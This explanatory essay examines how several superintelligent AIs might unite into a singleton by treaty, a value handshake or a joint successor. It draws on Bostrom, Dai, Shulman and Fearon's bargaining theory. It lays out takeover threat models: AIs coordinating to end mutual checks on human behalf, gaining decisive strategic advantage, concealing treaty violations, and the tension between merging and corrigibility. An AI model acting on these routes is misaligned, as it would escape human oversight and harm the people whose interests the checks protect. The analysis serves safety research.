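# Could Several Advanced AIs Merge into One? From a Multipolar World to a Singleton

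## What do "multipolar", "singleton" and "merger" mean here?

Writers on the long-term future of AI often sort possible worlds by how many independent agents hold power at the top. In a multipolar world there are several, and none can overrule the rest. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Some writers hope that a world with several roughly equal AIs would be safer for people than a world with one, because each AI would check the others, but this depends on the AIs remaining separate.

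Suppose that five AIs exist, all far more capable than any person, roughly equal to one another, and each with its own goals. None can defeat the other four, but they might agree to become a single decision-maker some years later. A war would destroy things that all of them want, and an endless series of separate bargains depends on promises that any of them might break. If the five could permanently commit to deciding jointly, each might expect to get more of what it wants than it could as an independent power. Such an agreement would end the multipolar world without any AI conquering another.

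### Multipolar worlds and singletons

The present system of states is multipolar. Neither the United States nor China can dictate to the other, and no higher body can dictate to either.

Definitions written with AI in mind tend to be based on the number of AIs. The entry *Multipolar Scenarios* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, describes a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, asks whether one or several superintelligences (AIs that far exceed people in nearly every field) will shape the future. It calls the case with several "multipolar", whether they cooperate or fight.

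*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten. He also allowed for a singleton without a government. A moral code might include a rule that its followers favour one another, and once enough agents followed it, it would be in the others' interest to join. The code would count as a singleton if it prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. But a world government on Earth would not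 count if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton doesn't have to be monolithic either. Bostrom compared it to a liberal democratic state, where a great many people with different goals decide through their representatives what the state does. So five AIs could form a singleton without becoming one program. They might keep separate goals, hardware and budgets, but set up a joint force able to defeat any member that breaks the rules and a joint procedure for deciding who gets which territory. This federation has both of Bostrom's powers. If each member instead keeps its own weapons and there is no joint force, the federation cannot stop a discontented member from turning on it, so it lacks the power to prevent threats from within. The entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, applies a looser test that requires humanity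 to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

The armed federation is multipolar if we count AIs, since there are five and no single one has taken over, but it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition. His definition is more useful to anyone who hopes that AIs will check one another, because five AIs bound by an unbreakable common policy no longer do so.

Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. A good one could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for space, which a world of many independent powers may be unable to do. He thought a bad one would be dangerous because it would have no rivals to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he pointed to the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands through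 chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. This is fairly weak evidence, because the number of sovereign states rose sharply during the twentieth century, even as international organisations multiplied.

### Goals, alignment and corrigibility

Arguments about merging usually describe an AI's goals with a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically by how much the AI wants them. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) imagined one AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. The paperclip AI assigns a value of 1 to any future in which at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 to every other future. The staple AI does the same for staples. Utility functions make it possible to state exactly what each AI would gain or lose from a deal, though real systems may contain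 nothing so simple.

An AI is aligned with the people it serves if its goals match what they want. An AI that runs a city's water supply is aligned with the residents if it cares about clean, cheap water as they do, but not if it cares only about low pumping costs. Because alignment is relative to particular people, five AIs could each be aligned with a different government, and an agent that pursued a combination of their goals might not be fully aligned with any of those governments.

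A corrigible AI lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. If the residents order the water system off for an inspection, a corrigible AI complies even if it considers the inspection pointless. Corrigibility may also hinder merging. In a 2019 forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai observed that if people can shut down an AI and its successors, that AI could seemingly not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way. The merged agent would have to let people shut it down, which one of the original AIs had never accepted.

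### From trade to merger

Agents can cooperate without becoming one agent. Possible arrangements range from loose to tight, and they differ mainly in what a party can do if it regrets joining.

| Arrangement | What the parties do | What a party can do if it changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Exchange goods or services, deal by deal | Stop trading |
| Revocable treaty | Follow shared rules while each keeps its own forces | Withdraw, and accept the others' displeasure |
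| Treaty with joint enforcement | Follow shared rules and create an enforcer stronger than any member | Argue or vote, but not leave |
| Joint successor | Design a new AI together and hand it their resources | Nothing effective once the handover is complete |
| Full merger | Give way to one agent that pursues a combination of their goals | No separate party remains to object |

One of the five AIs might trade computer chips for another's electricity. A revocable treaty might ban weapons in orbit for as long as all five choose to honour the ban. Most human treaties are also revocable. Japan and Germany both gave notice in 1933 that they were leaving the League of Nations, and the League could not make them stay.

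A treaty with joint enforcement is the first arrangement that the parties cannot leave, but only once the enforcer can defeat a member that defects. If the enforcer exists only on paper, or if each member can recall its forces, the treaty remains revocable. An enforcer that can defeat one rebel but not three acting together binds the members only while most of them are content. AIs that create a joint successor lose the ability to leave during the handover. An AI can still stop after transferring a tenth of its hardware, but not after transferring nearly all of it. A binding union is any arrangement that commits separate agents to joint decisions they cannot later abandon, and a merger is its strongest form.

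For people outside the union, it matters more whether the AIs can still leave than whether they become one program. While the AIs can leave, a government that gets bad terms from one of them can turn to another, and an AI that dislikes how its partners treat people can withdraw its support. Once they can no longer leave, they all offer people the same terms, even if they remain five separate programs. The number of programs is a poor guide in any case. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, pointed out that a group of minds able to modify themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function, which would leave as many programs as before but only one goal.

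Whether AIs form a federation or merge into one agent still matters for people, because a federation may include a member that favours them and can argue for them or outvote the rest. A merged agent has no separate members, so human interests keep whatever weight they were given when the parties agreed on its goals, unless its makers built in a way to change it.

Merging also requires a recipe for combining goals, and the obvious recipe does not always work. Dai proposed a third AI that would maximise a weighted average of the two original utility functions and receive all the information and assets of both, an arrangement that he thought AIs might find cheaper than perpetual trade. If the originals have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the new AI maximises

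U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the parties agree to give the first AI's goals.

The paperclip and staple AIs cannot both have 60% of the universe, but both can fail, either through a ruinous war or by splitting everything evenly. They therefore have good reason to look for a deal. Suppose a merged AI would have a 51% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued that, or a 49% chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued that instead. Under the formula with equal weights, pursuing paperclips scores 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255 and pursuing staples scores 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, so the merged AI puts everything into paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and refuses to merge. A different weight may reverse the choice, in which case the paperclip AI refuses.

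Both AIs might accept a successor that tossed a fair coin and then pursued the winner's goal, since each would have roughly a one-in-four chance of success instead of none. But under standard decision theory, a gamble between two outcomes is never better than the better of the two, so a successor that insisted on the coin toss would be irrational. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be able to agree only on an irrational successor. In this case, they could avoid the problem by tossing the coin first and then building an ordinary AI with the winner's goal, provided the loser can be relied on to go through with it.

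Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3 units. One try at the lock costs a dollar, which each could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from a try and goes ahead. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore reject that merger. "A combination of their goals" must then cover more than a weighted average, and the parties must agree on what their successor will believe as well as what it will want.

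### Three routes to one decision-maker

To win outright, one AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Even a striking lead in one technology may not be decisive, and participants in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion opened by Katja Grace (2014), disagreed about historical candidates. One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down large empires with a few hundred men each, but others replied that epidemics and local allies contributed much to these victories. The first participant also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world during its first year with the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had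 already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

One AI's copies might instead outgrow everyone else. Software is easy to copy, and an AI with money for hardware could run thousands of copies of itself. A group of copies that act for a shared goal is a copy clan, which some writers call a superorganism. Suppose five clans start out equal, one doubles in size every year, and the other four double every two years. The fast clan makes up half of the total after four years and about 89% after ten, without fighting anyone. Size alone would not make it a singleton, but at some point the others could no longer resist it.

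The argument about merging concerns a different possibility, that several AIs unite by agreement. Equal power makes it hard for any one AI to defeat the others, but it doesn't prevent them from making a deal. A balance among five AIs protects people against one of them seizing control, but it gives no comparable protection against all five joining together. The two routes could also be combined. Two of the AIs might unite to gain a decisive advantage over the other three, or a fast-growing clan might offer its rivals a merger while the rivals still had something to bargain with.

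### Where the idea comes from

In his note on singletons, Bostrom wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002. On 16 July 2008, Dai suggested on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. His message about paperclips and staples followed in September. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the question to a much wider readership. Its chapter on multipolar scenarios includes a treaty as one way that several superintelligences could end up as a singleton. Grace led readers through the book on LessWrong that autumn. Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he complained that few people had noticed its implications. He traced the discussion back to "at least" 2009, although his own messages were from 2008. Later forum posts discussed whether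 AIs could make credible commitments to one another, and one from February 2023 returned to the premise under the title "Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?"

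## How does Bostrom get from many superintelligences to one?

Most of the chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* deals with wages, population and welfare after machine intelligence arrives, but in the last eight pages Bostrom considers how a singleton might still form later. One power could pull ahead in a second technological leap. Organisations whose members all share one goal could grow far larger than human organisations can. The powers could also unite by treaty, the only one of these three routes that relies on agreement.

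Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and he hedges nearly every step. His one general argument is the long trend towards larger political units, which he had already cited in 2005. He admits in an endnote that the strength of this trend depends on how we measure it. A hunter-gatherer tribe might have had a hundred members, while the largest states now have over a billion. That is an increase of seven orders of magnitude, and one more would put everyone in a single unit. But the world's population was so small when tribes were the largest units that one tribe might have held as much as a thousandth of it. By share of population, the largest unit has grown by only about two orders of magnitude. Bostrom thinks the share is the better measure here, partly because digital minds may cause a population explosion. On either measure, the trend doesn't explain how a single unit would come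 to contain everyone.

### A second technological leap

The first transition, from human-level machines to superintelligence, might be too gradual to produce a single winner. Bostrom compared six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the runner-up trailed the leader by between one month and five years. If the transition takes decades, projects separated by gaps like these will be going through it at the same time.

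A later breakthrough could put one of them far ahead of the others. In Bostrom's main example, the first superintelligent minds are emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. They might invent an AI that can improve itself, and whoever owned it could leave the rest behind. A breakthrough in nanotechnology or weapons might have the same effect.

The leap would have to be large enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and it would also have to be fast. Let L be the leader's head start, D the time a rival needs to steal or copy the breakthrough, and T the time the leader needs to turn the breakthrough into dominance. The leader wins if

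T < L and T < D.

Bostrom imagines two projects only a few days apart, in a world where machine researchers work thousands or millions of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a three-day head start equals about eight years of human research, so T could easily be shorter than L. But spies would also work faster. Bostrom acknowledges that if copying speeds up as much as invention does, T and D shrink together and the leader gains nothing. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how fast the leap is compared with everything else going on at the time. He adds that the faster events are already moving after the first leap, the less the second leap will tend to stand out.

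The leader would also benefit from progress speeding up during the leap. In an example from an earlier chapter of *Superintelligence*, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later reaches the nine-month point 15 months after the leader started, when the leader has already been strongly superintelligent for three months.

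A power with a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others favoured launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be less restrained. Few people would stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, but an AI that values each extra unit of resources as much as the last would take that bet if the odds were even slightly in its favour. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can then push out the other twenty-five. A unified AI doesn't have this problem. Retaliation might not deter it either, because it could lose nine-tenths of its population and restore them from backups.

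Backups make an attack less dangerous for the attacker, but they also protect the defenders if those are digital too. The defenders could recover even if an attack destroyed nine-tenths of them, so to win completely, the aggressor must find every backup or seize all the hardware that could run one.

Bostrom offers much less support for the claim that a large enough second leap will be available. He calls this leap hypothetical and says his remarks on how a leader would use it are speculation. One reason to expect a fast first leap is that new software could immediately exploit a stock of existing computers, but he notes that this reason does not apply to the second. His argument is a reason to doubt that a tie after the first leap would be permanent, but we can't infer from it how likely the tie is to break.

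### Superorganisms and scale

Employees in large organisations hide their mistakes, compete for promotion and leave with trade secrets, and their employers pay for supervisors, audits and bonuses to limit the damage. Economists call these agency problems, and they get worse as an organisation grows. An organisation whose members all wanted the same thing would avoid most of these problems.

Bostrom's argument that such organisations would spread comes from Carl Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which concerns groups of emulations that will sacrifice themselves for their clan. Suppose two firms each need 1,000 workers for one month of the year and 200 for the other eleven. The first employs emulations that insist on staying alive, and the law forbids it to delete them or suspend them indefinitely, so it pays for 12,000 worker-months a year. The second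 employs a copy clan whose members accept deletion when demand falls, so it pays for only 3,200 and can spend the difference on more hardware and more copies. It can also create many variations of each worker and keep only the most productive.

If many firms compete in this way, self-sacrificing minds make up a growing share of the population, even if nobody set out to favour them. In a LessWrong wiki entry, Altair and Sotala attribute the advantage mostly to how easily such clans can duplicate minds and preserve the individuals with useful traits. If the law lets employers delete emulations without their consent, however, the first firm can cut its staff too. This reduces the clan's advantage, though the clan still saves on supervision and never has to overcome its workers' resistance.

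Shulman and Bostrom both apply the argument beyond emulations. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk at the Oxford Martin School, Shulman (2010) applied it to any software that could replace human labour in almost every job. The essay *AGIs as collectives* gives a reason to expect large groups of copies even without emulations. Anyone who trains one artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's), will have a strong incentive to run many copies, and the copies will work better if they share what they learn.

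A superorganism needs members committed to a common goal, whether or not they are copies of the same original. Copying a mind is not enough to produce that commitment. If Bob is selfish, his copy is selfish too, but each cares about himself, so they may compete for the same computer. Bostrom points out that building a superorganism therefore requires a partial solution to the control problem, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. The makers must be able to give many agents the same goal, though not necessarily any goal they like. He assumes that techniques for doing this may become feasible once the agents are digital, and most of the argument depends on that assumption.

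A clan copied from a single person might also lack talent in some areas. Bostrom suggests starting with someone gifted in many fields and training the copies for different jobs, such as accountant or electrical engineer. This gives the clan a range of skills, though not of underlying talents. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* and the discussion below it, Dai (2019) suggested that AGIs would have less trouble with this. An employer who picks the best emulation for each task gets workers with different values, whereas copies of one AGI could probably specialise and keep the same values. He therefore expected clans of AGIs to grow larger than clans of emulations.

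Dai's post is mainly about firms. Many industries have economies of scale, because a large firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales and a large network is worth more to each user. Mergers between monopolies in different industries can also benefit both owners and customers. Suppose one monopoly makes chips for $2 each, another puts one chip into each robot at no further cost, and customers buy 10 − P robots at a price of P dollars. The chip maker earns most by charging $6. The robot maker then charges $8 and sells two robots, and the two firms together make a profit of $12. If they merge and the robot division gets its chips at cost, the most profitable price falls to $6, sales double to four robots, and the profit rises to $16.

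Human firms stop growing despite such gains because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, most of those costs would disappear. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai saw nothing, on efficiency grounds alone, to stop copies of one AGI from running the entire economy. He thought it quite plausible that some countries would foresee this, nationalise everything under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader or a small group, and then outcompete countries that refused.

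This version requires less of the AIs than merging does. They don't need explicit utility functions, and nobody has to find a compromise between their goals. Even if the AGIs were perfectly corrigible and all obeyed the same person, the result could still be a singleton with that person in charge.

Clans would be especially good at coercion. Shulman described a state that carefully tests one loyal emulation, saves it, and runs billions of copies as police, soldiers and officials. After a short period of work, the state replaces each copy with a fresh one from the saved original, before its loyalties can drift. There could be one such copy for every other resident. In the passage that *Superintelligence* reproduces, Shulman noted that a state could use this force to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a totalitarian regime permanent. It would help a government keep territory it already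 had, but a neighboring government could build the same force.

### Why growth might stop before one clan is left

Lower coordination costs remove one limit on an organisation's growth, but to displace its rivals it also needs some advantage from being larger. If costs per unit fall until a clan runs a tenth of the world economy and then stay level, a clan with 40% of the economy is no more efficient than one with 10%, and neither drives the other out. A technique that all five clans possess also gives none of them an advantage over the others. Each could absorb the firms in its own territory, which would replace thousands of companies with five clans.

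Shared goals may not entirely remove this limit. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Dai's post, said that in his experience of large companies, the difficulty was understanding the company's large and complicated plan, rather than wanting something different from the company. Explaining such a plan takes a lot of work even when workers are perfectly loyal. Dai replied that a huge firm could let its divisions run like separate companies, with the chief executive stepping in only where coordination was useful. Shah worried that each division would then become a monopoly, with no outside competitor to show that it was doing badly. Dai thought separate accounts for each division would reveal the losses, though he agreed that a division's value to the rest of the firm might be hard to judge.

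Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and Dai could not find where Hanson had listed the other factors. Hanson had already answered Shulman's paper at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias.

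Law and politics also limit merging. Shah observed that monopolies often want to merge even now, but the law stops them. Dai thought competition between countries would weaken these laws, since a country that kept them would grow more slowly. He pointed out that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. The theory was wrong about the Soviet Union, and Dai also called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

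Shah then asked what eliminates an inefficient country. A bankrupt firm closes, but a slow-growing country can survive indefinitely if nobody invades it. Dai conceded that such a country would not disappear, but expected it to lose bargaining power until its views hardly affected the future. This would be more serious if growth were very fast, and Shulman considered economies that might double in weeks. If two economies start at the same size and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five, the first will be about six times as large after a year. Shulman thought a large enough lead could let one power disarm the others. A slower country might avoid this by copying its rival's methods or by joining with others against it.

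Bostrom claims less than Dai does. He says that organisations could grow and that this could facilitate a singleton. He defends the link between shared goals and lower internal costs, but he leaves a full analysis of political scale to other disciplines and accepts that the same technologies might cause fragmentation. He also suggests that the extra uncertainty is a reason to take a singleton more seriously. That holds only for someone who began by thinking a singleton very unlikely, since anyone who already expected one because of the historical trend now has a reason to be less confident.

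### Unification by treaty

According to Bostrom, a treaty could end arms races and the scramble for space, gains he had earlier credited to a good singleton. The powers could also avoid wars, hold back dangerous inventions and test new kinds of AI thoroughly before using them. Common rules could protect digital and biological minds from abuse and guarantee a minimum standard of living, although that guarantee would require some control over population. An AI that can achieve nearly all its goals with a modest share of resources would have a further reason to sign, because it would prefer a guaranteed share to a struggle that might leave it with nothing.

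Large gains do not guarantee a deal, as overfishing and military spending show today. Bostrom examines three obstacles: checking that everyone is complying, stopping anyone who isn't, and agreeing on how to divide the gains.

Checking compliance with a treaty is difficult even when both sides want the treaty. Two nuclear rivals might both be safer without their bombs, but each fears that the other will hide some. Inspectors cost money, may steal secrets, and may still miss a hidden weapon. Machine intelligence would improve both inspection and concealment, and a group of digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical trace. Bostrom therefore declines to predict whether monitoring would become cheaper overall.

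Reliable lie detection would help, since inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of any violation. But a leader could order subordinates to build the weapon and hide it from everyone, including the leader, then erase the memory of giving the order and truthfully deny knowing of any violation. Bostrom proposes that states have their officials regularly tested for any intention to cheat on present or future treaties. This works only if the tests begin before anyone can give such an order. In an endnote he adds that some AIs might have hidden compartments that are very hard to find, while AIs built for transparency might be easier to inspect than any brain. Others might also pressure an AI to become transparent by refusing to deal with it unless it showed its source code.

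Detecting cheating is enough when the threat of ending the treaty deters it, but not when the cheat would gain so much that it no longer cared how the others responded. The parties would then need a joint enforcer they all trusted, and Bostrom proposes that they oversee its design together. He says that to enforce a treaty on matters of survival, it would in effect have to be a singleton. He again assumes that the builders can reliably give an AI the goals they choose, arguing that they may be superintelligent themselves and therefore far better at this than we are. If they are not good enough, their enforcer could be as dangerous as any other uncontrolled superintelligence.

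The United States proposed something similar in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly to an international agency, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. *Superintelligence* recounts that Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Better inspection would not have met this objection, because even a completely reliable enforcer is unattractive to a party that expects to be outvoted on how to use it.

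The last obstacle is dividing the gains. If two people can make a dollar together but each insists on sixty cents, they make nothing. Machines might find this easier or harder because some could make commitments they cannot break, and prove it by letting others read their code. Suppose a deal needs the consent of all five AIs, and one commits, before anyone else acts, to reject any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains. The other four must then share the remaining 1% or get nothing. They could protect themselves by committing first to refuse all unfair offers, but the advantage still goes to whoever commits first. If two AIs have made incompatible demands that they cannot withdraw, there is no deal and there may be a war.

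Bostrom hopes that the parties would settle on some standard of fairness because each expected the others to choose it, much as two people who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station. A shared preference for fairness would make this more likely, if people managed to pass it on to the machines. He doesn't claim to know the outcome, and says in an endnote that a definitive verdict must await further analysis.

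In another endnote, Bostrom considers the possibility that some agents value autonomy for its own sake, but he treats it as relatively minor, especially when the stakes are enormous. He may be dismissing it too quickly. A comprehensive treaty with an enforcer takes away the autonomy such an agent values, so the other parties might have to offer it a great deal in return, and they might have nothing it would accept.

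Bostrom writes that a singleton formed by treaty might arise "almost immediately", and he sees no clear reason why hard bargaining would long delay an agreement if there is ever going to be one. That leaves open how likely an agreement is. If the parties fail to agree, he expects they might fight, in which case either one faction wins and forms a singleton or the conflict never ends. He says little about a long armed peace, in which the powers neither unite nor go to war. But after the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union remained separate and hostile for more than forty years without fighting each other directly.

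## Why would evenly matched AIs unite rather than fight or trade?

Evenly matched AIs would unite only if they expected to gain more from a union than from war or trade. The waste of war alone is not a reason to merge, because they could avoid war by keeping an armed peace, as the two Cold War superpowers did, and could also trade.

### The value handshake

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined such a union in "The Hour I First Believed", a post about cooperation between agents in different universes. He published it on April Fool's Day, but Issawiki's entry on it, also titled *The Hour I First Believed*, treats it as serious. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet somewhere in between.

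Alexander lists several reasons for evenly matched AIs not to fight. Either might lose everything. Both would have to spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. Victory might leave the winner so weak that a third party could finish it off, and the loser might be able to wreck everything, perhaps even destroy the universe. If both could predict who would win, and how, there would be little point in fighting.

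Alexander thought AIs that trusted each other could do better than dividing the universe by treaty. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can replace their programs with a successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This is a value handshake, an agreement in which AIs with different goals avoid conflict by adopting a compromise. The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suits best, without trading, and would deal with outsiders as a single agent.

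Some of Alexander's reasons are stronger than others. Building weapons and fighting would reduce the two AIs' combined resources, but the risk of losing would not, because one AI's 40% chance of losing everything is the other's 40% chance of winning everything. That risk favours a deal only if the AIs are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of all or nothing. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would care only about what the war used up or destroyed.

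### What merging saves over trade

In his July 2008 message, Dai compared two AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the expense of getting a larger workforce to act in the company's interest. Dai thought the third AI he proposed would avoid most agency costs because its builders would need to check its goals only once, while building it. He expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

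Suppose trading wastes 3 units of resources a year. Two companies should stay separate if merging would add 4 units a year in agency costs. But two AIs that could use 15 units to build a trustworthy successor, with no agency costs afterwards, would recover those units in five years and save 3 units a year after that.

Dai thought that if minds modified themselves to share a goal instead of merging, someone would have to verify and enforce the change, perhaps a trusted third party. The process might therefore stop once only two groups remained, because there would be no third party. He also admitted that his argument seems to treat every intelligence as optimising for a goal, a view he had argued against. He suggested that an AI might first satisfy the goals that don't fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, and then optimise for the rest.

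This comparison leaves out some drawbacks of merging. The AIs must agree at the outset on how much weight each one's goals will have permanently, which makes the bargain especially hard. They may also be unable to correct a mistake in their successor.

### Why rational parties still fight

Dai's comparison assumes peace. If AIs cannot rely on peace, they have a different reason to bind themselves. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), explains when rational parties cannot rely on peace. Fearon first asks why two sides would fight a war that harms them both instead of agreeing on the likely result in advance.

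In one of his examples, two states must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The divisions that every party prefers to open conflict make up the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, then A's share x is in the bargaining range when

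p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The parties don't have to be equal. Even if A were certain to win, fighting would bring it only $80, so it would do better to let B keep $10 and avoid the war. So Alexander's AIs could know exactly who would win and still have a reason to negotiate.

Private information is one reason two sides might fight despite this range. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and each may gain by exaggerating. Say A thinks a war is equally likely to cost B $5 or $40. B will accept a demand for $55 in either case, but will accept a demand for $90 only if its costs are high. Demanding $90 gives A $90 half the time and a war worth $30 the other half. The average is $60, which is more than a certain $55, so A takes a 50% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were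 high.

Fearon cites the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its army was good, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

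Parties that know everything about each other may still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. States are in the same position when attacking first gives a large advantage. If either side in the $100 dispute would win 75% of the time by striking first, each needs at least $55 not to attack, so a deal would require at least $110.

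This is a commitment problem, in which a mutually beneficial deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Concessions can also cause commitment problems if they make the recipient stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and a costly war followed. One of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more.

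A third explanation is that the parties cannot divide what they want. For example, two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon found this less convincing, because the parties could compensate each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. But something must hold the loser of a lottery to the result, as with the coin toss between the paperclip and staple AIs. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes the same point about two countries drawing lots for a holy site.

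A binding union removes the commitment problem, because no party can later abandon the terms. It also makes lotteries and compensation enforceable, which should settle most disputes over indivisible things. It helps much less with private information. Merged AIs would have no secrets from each other, but they must agree on terms before they merge, when each may still gain by bluffing.

### How a shift in power makes promises valuable

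Two AIs that are fairly evenly matched today may not stay that way. Suppose the future is worth 100 units to A and B together, 10 now and 90 later. A has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but only a 30% chance of winning one later, because B is growing faster. War at either time destroys 10% of what remains, and the winner takes the rest.

If A attacks now, 90 units survive. A expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 units and B expects 0.4 × 90 = 36.

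B would like to give A enough to prevent an attack, but it has only the first 10 units to offer immediately. It can promise A a large share of the other 90, but when they arrive, B will be able to fight a war worth 0.7 × 81 = 56.7 units to it. It will not settle for less than that, whatever it promised, which leaves A at most 90 − 56.7 = 33.3 units. A can therefore expect no more than 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 units from peace, so it attacks.

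| Outcome | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 54 | 36 |
| Peace without binding promises | At most 43.3 | At least 56.7 |
| Binding union | 54 to 64 | 36 to 46 |

A binding union that gives A between 54 and 64 units leaves both at least as well off as war. If A gets 59, each is 5 units better off than in a war. The union has to bind B before B becomes stronger, since afterwards B would have no reason to accept those terms.

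Neither AI has misjudged the other here, and neither enjoys fighting. Fearon explains preventive wars between states in the same way. A declining power may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

With a smaller shift in power, the AIs might not need a union at all. If A's chance of winning later is q, the most it can expect from peace without binding promises is

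10 + 90 − (1 − q) × 81 = 19 + 81q.

This exceeds 54 when q is above about 0.43. A might therefore tolerate a fall in its chances from 0.6 to 0.45, but not to 0.3. Two AIs could remain independent and trade if their relative strength changed slowly, but they would have much more reason to unite if they grew at very different rates.

B could also try to slow its own rise. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. If B gave A enough hardware to keep A's later chance of winning well above 0.43, the two might stay at peace without uniting. This would work only if B could not easily take the hardware back.

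### How the AIs could fail to agree

So far A and B have agreed on their chances of winning. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning a war now at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.55. A then wants at least 0.6 × 90 = 54 units and B wants at least 0.55 × 90 = 49.5. These add up to 103.5, so no division satisfies both. More generally, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Less destructive wars leave even less room for disagreement. If war destroyed only 1% of what they are dividing, estimates that added up to 1.02 would rule out a deal.

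Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If so, A and B could resolve their disagreement by sharing what they know. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, is less hopeful because an AI's initial beliefs about how others behave may depend on accidents of its training, such as the random numbers it started from or the opponents it faced. Two AIs that began with different beliefs could see the same evidence and still disagree about whether a threat was a bluff.

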